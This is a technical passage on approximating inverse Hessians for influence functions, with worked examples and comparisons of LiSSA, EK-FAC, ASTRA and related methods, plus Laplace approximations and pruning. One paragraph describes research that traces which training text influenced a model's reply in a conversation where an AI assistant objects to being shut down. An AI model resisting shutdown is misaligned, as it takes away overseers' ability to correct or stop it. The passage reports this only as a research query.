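For a large network, the inverse has to come from an iterative method. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that conjugate gradients are less common here because the method needs the full dataset at every iteration. Koh and Liang found it more efficient to use LiSSA, which can work with minibatches. To approximate A⁻¹v for a curvature matrix A, LiSSA starts with r = v and repeats

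r ← v + (I − A/c) r

where c is a scaling constant, usually at least as large as the biggest eigenvalue of A. The final estimate is r/c. Each iteration needs one product of A with a vector.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the recursion sums the geometric series 1 + (1 − λ/c) + (1 − λ/c)² + … (the matrix version is called the Neumann series). It converges to c/λ only if λ/c is between 0 and 2. If λ is negative, each term is larger than the one before.

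Even a small negative eigenvalue makes the sum diverge. If λ is −0.01c, each term is 1.01 times the previous one, so after 1,000 iterations the newest term is about 21,000 times as large as the first. The sum is then about 2.1 million instead of the correct −100. An eigenvalue of this relative size is realistic, since Cai and colleagues found negative eigenvalues up to about a tenth of the largest positive one in magnitude during language-model pretraining.

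Zhu and Cangelosi's error bound for LiSSA has the same restriction. It requires the norm of I − A/c to be below 1, which fails if A has a single negative or zero eigenvalue. With a negative eigenvalue, running LiSSA for longer makes the estimate worse.

Small positive eigenvalues make the series converge slowly. For an eigenvalue of 0.00001c, the full series sums to 100,000, but the first 1,000 terms sum to only about 995. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping after K iterations has roughly the same effect as adding damping of c/K.

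Minibatches make c harder to choose. Grosse and colleagues' convergence condition applies to every minibatch matrix, not only the average. Tatzel and colleagues found that minibatches tend to overestimate the largest curvatures, so a value of c that suits the full dataset may be too small for individual batches.

### Damping, Gauss-Newton and EK-FAC

Koh and Liang's remedy was to damp the Hessian. As with a Newton step, the damping δ has to exceed the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, and the result is very sensitive to δ when the two are close. At (0.3, 0.3), δ = 0.72 gives a self-influence of +14.9 and δ = 0.74 gives −14.9.

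Later work replaced H with G. This makes the damped matrix positive definite for any positive δ, so LiSSA converges if c is large enough. In the example, the self-influence is −0.53 for δ = 0.1 and −0.13 for δ = 1. Both have the right sign, but the size still depends heavily on the damping.

Even with a safe matrix, LiSSA can need thousands of iterations for each query, and each iteration requires at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, which approximates the damped inverse without iterating. They report accuracy similar to LiSSA's with far less computation. They applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models in earlier work were vision transformers with 300 million.

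They used the method to look for training text that influenced particular outputs. One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a ship's computer asks its crew why they have to leave.

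These examples are plausible, but they do not show that removing the passages would change the model's answer. Grosse and colleagues analysed only the feedforward layers of pretrained models and searched only part of the training data. They also expected the method to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. They checked their estimates against a quantity that Bae and colleagues had proposed as a substitute for retraining.

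### The question the repaired estimate answers

That quantity is the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the trained weights, wherever training stopped, and zᵢ(θ) the network's outputs on example i. The response is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ D(zᵢ(θ), zᵢ(θˢ)) + ε ℓₘ(θ) + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is the Bregman divergence of the output loss ℓ:

D(z, zˢ) = ℓ(z) − ℓ(zˢ) − ∇ℓ(zˢ)ᵀ(z − zˢ)

For squared error, this is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. A positive ε improves the fit to example m and a negative ε worsens it, while the other two terms keep the predictions and the weights close to their current values.

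When ε is zero, θˢ minimises this objective, so the gradient there is zero even if training was incomplete. The slope of D with respect to the outputs is also zero at zˢ. That slope takes the place of the errors in the residual term, so R vanishes and the Hessian of the objective is exactly G + δI. The earlier derivation now works without any further assumption about the training loss and gives

dθ/dε = −(G + δI)⁻¹∇ℓₘ

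In this setting, G is therefore the exact Hessian of a different objective. The two-weight network shows how different the two objectives can be. Starting from (0.3, 0.3) with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the influence function predicts that both weights will move to 0.398, and the exact proximal response is 0.390. But if we retrain to convergence from the same point, both weights end at 1 whether or not the example is upweighted, so the whole change from 0.3 comes from training for longer.

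Bae and colleagues divide the difference between an influence estimate and real retraining into five parts:

1. **Warm-start gap:** retraining from the original starting weights can reach a different solution from continuing at θˢ.
2. **Proximity gap:** damping penalises movement away from θˢ.
3. **Non-convergence gap:** real retraining also continues the unfinished training.
4. **Linearisation error:** the influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line.
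5. **Solver error:** LiSSA only approximates the inverse.

Each part of the difference was measured by removing 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, from models for classification, regression, image reconstruction and language modelling. The first three parts accounted for most of the difference in neural networks. For a small transformer trained for 10 epochs, the non-convergence gap was the largest. Only the last two parts separate the influence estimate from the proximal response.

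For classifiers trained on 10% of the MNIST handwritten digits, they compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of retraining:

| Network | Correlation with retraining from the original start | Correlation with retraining from θˢ | Correlation with proximal response | Rank correlation with proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
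| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The influence function estimates closely match the proximal response, although LeNet's lower rank correlation suggests that a few examples with large effects account for much of its score. Some agreement is expected because the influence function is the linear approximation to the proximal response. The result shows that the approximation and the solver are accurate, but not that the proximal response predicts anything useful about ordinary training.

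The low correlations with retraining also call for cautious interpretation, because removing one example usually changes a network very little and a correlation based on 20 removals is noisy. A better test removes many examples at once and averages over several training runs.

### Does more accurate curvature improve the predictions?

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is such a test. Researchers pick random subsets of the training data, retrain on each subset with several random seeds, and average the outcome for a test example. They then predict the outcome for each subset by summing the influence scores of its members. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, so a score of 1 means the predictions rank every subset correctly.

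Hong and colleagues used this score to compare the exact Hessian with increasingly rough approximations. They trained small networks on the Digits dataset, which has 1,797 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The networks used tanh activations, which are smooth, so R can be nonzero within layers as well as between them. For each setting, they retrained 5,000 networks, using 50 random seeds for each of 100 subsets that each contained half the data.

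The exact Hessian generally did best, though sometimes only about as well as G. After G came its within-layer blocks, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. For a network with eight layers of 16 units, the table shows how much each replacement contributed to the total fall in LDS from H to K-FAC:

| Replacement | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H with G | 72% | 19% | 5% |
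| G with its within-layer blocks | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Within-layer blocks with EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC with K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues describe the first figure as a drop of 71.6 percentage points, but the entries for each training length add up to 100% apart from rounding, so they are shares of the total fall in LDS. They don't show how large that fall was, and the same percentage can mean different amounts at different training lengths.

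The pattern is consistent with R shrinking as the errors shrink. Hong and colleagues directly measured the size of H − G relative to H and found that it fell sharply during training, then levelled off.

The exact Hessian did surprisingly well after 10 epochs, given that the derivation does not apply there. Hong and colleagues used no damping. They ignored eigenvalues with magnitudes below 0.0001 and inverted the rest, keeping the signs of the negative ones. Negative eigenvalues therefore did not ruin the scores in this experiment. But Hong and colleagues did not test taking absolute values or leaving out the negative eigenvalues, so it is unclear whether the negative eigenvalues helped.

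The treatment of small eigenvalues may also have favoured H. Inverting G multiplies the gradient by almost 10,000 along a direction whose eigenvalue is just above the cutoff. Adding R can move such an eigenvalue away from zero, and damping would have limited the amplification for G. Hong and colleagues warn that the uncertainty was larger for deep networks and short training, where dropping R had the largest effect.

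After 1,000 epochs, ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for almost half of the drop in LDS. Abreu and colleagues lost much less performance when they ignored this curvature in training language models, but an optimizer can correct a poor direction at the next step.

Wang and colleagues improved on EK-FAC without changing the matrix they were trying to invert. Their method, ASTRA, looks for the s that satisfies (G + δI)s = ∇f:

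1. Start with the EK-FAC estimate of s.
2. Use a minibatch to measure how far s is from satisfying the equation.
3. Multiply this error by the EK-FAC inverse and subtract a fraction of the result from s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

EK-FAC is used here as a preconditioner, which makes the curvature more even across directions and speeds up convergence. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. In the four settings that compared it with plain LiSSA-style iteration, a learning rate of 0.01 always worked for ASTRA, while the plain iteration needed rates between 0.01 and 1. Like Adam's rescaling, this preconditioning leaves the number of negative eigenvalues unchanged, so it would not make the iteration safe for an indefinite H.

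Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on regression tasks, image classifiers and GPT-2, which they fine-tuned 1,000 times to measure the true effects. ASTRA improved the LDS in almost every setting, reaching about 0.5 in many of them. Averaging the influence scores over several trained models often raised the LDS to 0.6. The largest improvement was for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the averaged scores had an LDS of 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, which ASTRA can correct for.

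An LDS of 0.5 or 0.6 is far from perfect but much more encouraging than the correlations with single retrainings. Influence functions can contain information about retraining even when their assumptions are false.

Much of this information comes from nearly flat directions. Wang and colleagues limited the scores to directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS rose substantially as they included flatter directions. Damping suppresses these same directions, so too much damping can stabilize the inverse but make the prediction worse. Neither this experiment nor ASTRA tests whether R is useful, because both use only G.

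Adding up individual influences has its own limits, however accurate the inverse is. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give the example of two near-duplicates that each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one. They include a second-order term for these interactions:

(1/2N²) uᵀH_f u

Here u is the sum of the vectors H⁻¹∇ℓₘ for the group, and H_f is the Hessian of f. In practice, a damped Gauss-Newton matrix replaces H in this sum. An indefinite H_f doesn't make the calculation unstable, because the formula multiplies by H_f rather than inverting it. With the new term, the method predicted the effects of removing groups better than ordinary influence functions on all six combinations of dataset and model. When used to help choose instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, it did best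 on five of seven tasks.

### Testing language models on controlled data

Training data usually contain so many related passages that it is hard to say which ones an influence function should find. In November 2026, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues created a clearer test in *Under the Influence* by training GPT-2-type models with and without particular kinds of evidence. They studied four grammatical phenomena and a set of facts, using up to 5.6 billion training tokens.

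For each property, they trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences containing it. They kept only the test questions that the first model answered correctly and the second did not. To isolate the property, they ranked sentences by their influence on the correct answer minus influence on a matching wrong answer, then counted how many of the top 10 came from the removed set.

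They compared three ways of handling curvature. GradSim ignores curvature and compares gradients directly. TrackStar uses an empirical Fisher matrix built from compressed gradients of the training data and the queries. K-FAC approximates G. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, which is necessary because their scoring method uses the matrix's inverse square root, and an indefinite matrix has no real inverse square root.

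K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top 10 results contained the target construction. The best result for reflexives, such as "The boy hurt himself", was only 30%. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind, but at most 35% of the top results mentioned both parts of the fact. GradSim was consistently the weakest. K-FAC was therefore the most reliable overall, although these experiments did not compare it with G or H.

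Simple keyword search found the right sentences for reflexives 100% of the time and matched the best influence method on one other phenomenon. But an influence function isn't necessarily wrong when it selects different sentences, because many of the other sentences K-FAC selected contained related evidence, such as "the boy hurt his knee". The factual test is also less clear, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points.

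EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues barely helped in a smaller comparison on the grammatical phenomena, where the average share of correct results was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC. Hong and colleagues found a clearer advantage for EK-FAC, but they used no damping, and damping would have made errors in small eigenvalues matter less. They also measured the predicted effects of whole groups of examples, whereas Sindlinger and colleagues looked only at the top of the ranking.

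Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with one random seed and searched a sample of about 5 million sentences. Their results support using curvature information to find relevant training text, but do not show that removing the 10 highest-ranked sentences would change a model's answer.

### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation estimates how uncertain we should be about a network's weights. It places a normal distribution around the trained weights, with the inverse Hessian of the negative log-posterior as the covariance matrix. The negative log-posterior combines the training loss with a prior over the weights. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the variance is 1 divided by the eigenvalue.

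A negative eigenvalue would mean a negative variance, which is impossible. At (0.3, 0.3) in the two-weight network, H gives a variance of −1.37 along (1, 1) if we ignore the prior. The usual solution replaces H with G and adds the prior, which acts as damping. With a damping constant of 1, the variances are 0.85 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). The second value comes entirely from the prior, because G has no curvature in that direction.

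These variances are valid but may still be misleading. The loss still falls along (1, 1), so a normal distribution centred at (0.3, 0.3) is in the wrong place. As with influence functions, replacing H with G fixes the inverse but does not make the trained weights a minimum.

### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning removes weights from a network, and quantisation stores them with fewer bits. Both can use an inverse Hessian to decide how to adjust the remaining weights. The classical Optimal Brain Surgeon rule estimates that removing weight q raises the loss by

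w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

This assumes the network is at a minimum. At (0.3, 0.3), the rule predicts that removing one weight and adjusting the other will lower the loss by 0.33. But removing either weight makes the output zero whatever the other weight is, so the loss rises from 0.414 to 0.5.

Many modern methods avoid this problem by working on one layer at a time. Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, describe methods that use the Hessian of a layerwise reconstruction loss. If X contains the layer's inputs and W its original weights, the aim is to find compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

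‖WX − ŴX‖²

The outputs are linear in Ŵ, so the Hessian has no residual term and equals 2XXᵀ for each row of Ŵ. Its curvature along v is 2‖Xᵀv‖², which is never negative, even if the full network's loss has negative curvature. Correlated inputs can still make the matrix nearly singular, but a little damping makes it safe to invert.

However, a layerwise loss cannot represent interactions between layers. Yusupov and colleagues compressed pairs of layer types in four language models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. Compressing some pairs together caused more damage than the sum of the damage from compressing each type separately. To predict which pairs would interact, they approximated the empirical Fisher matrix across layers. On a network of about 8,000 parameters, small enough for an exact check, the approximation reached an R² of only 42% against the true Hessian. Even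 so, in the language models it identified many of the layers and pairs that were most sensitive to compression.
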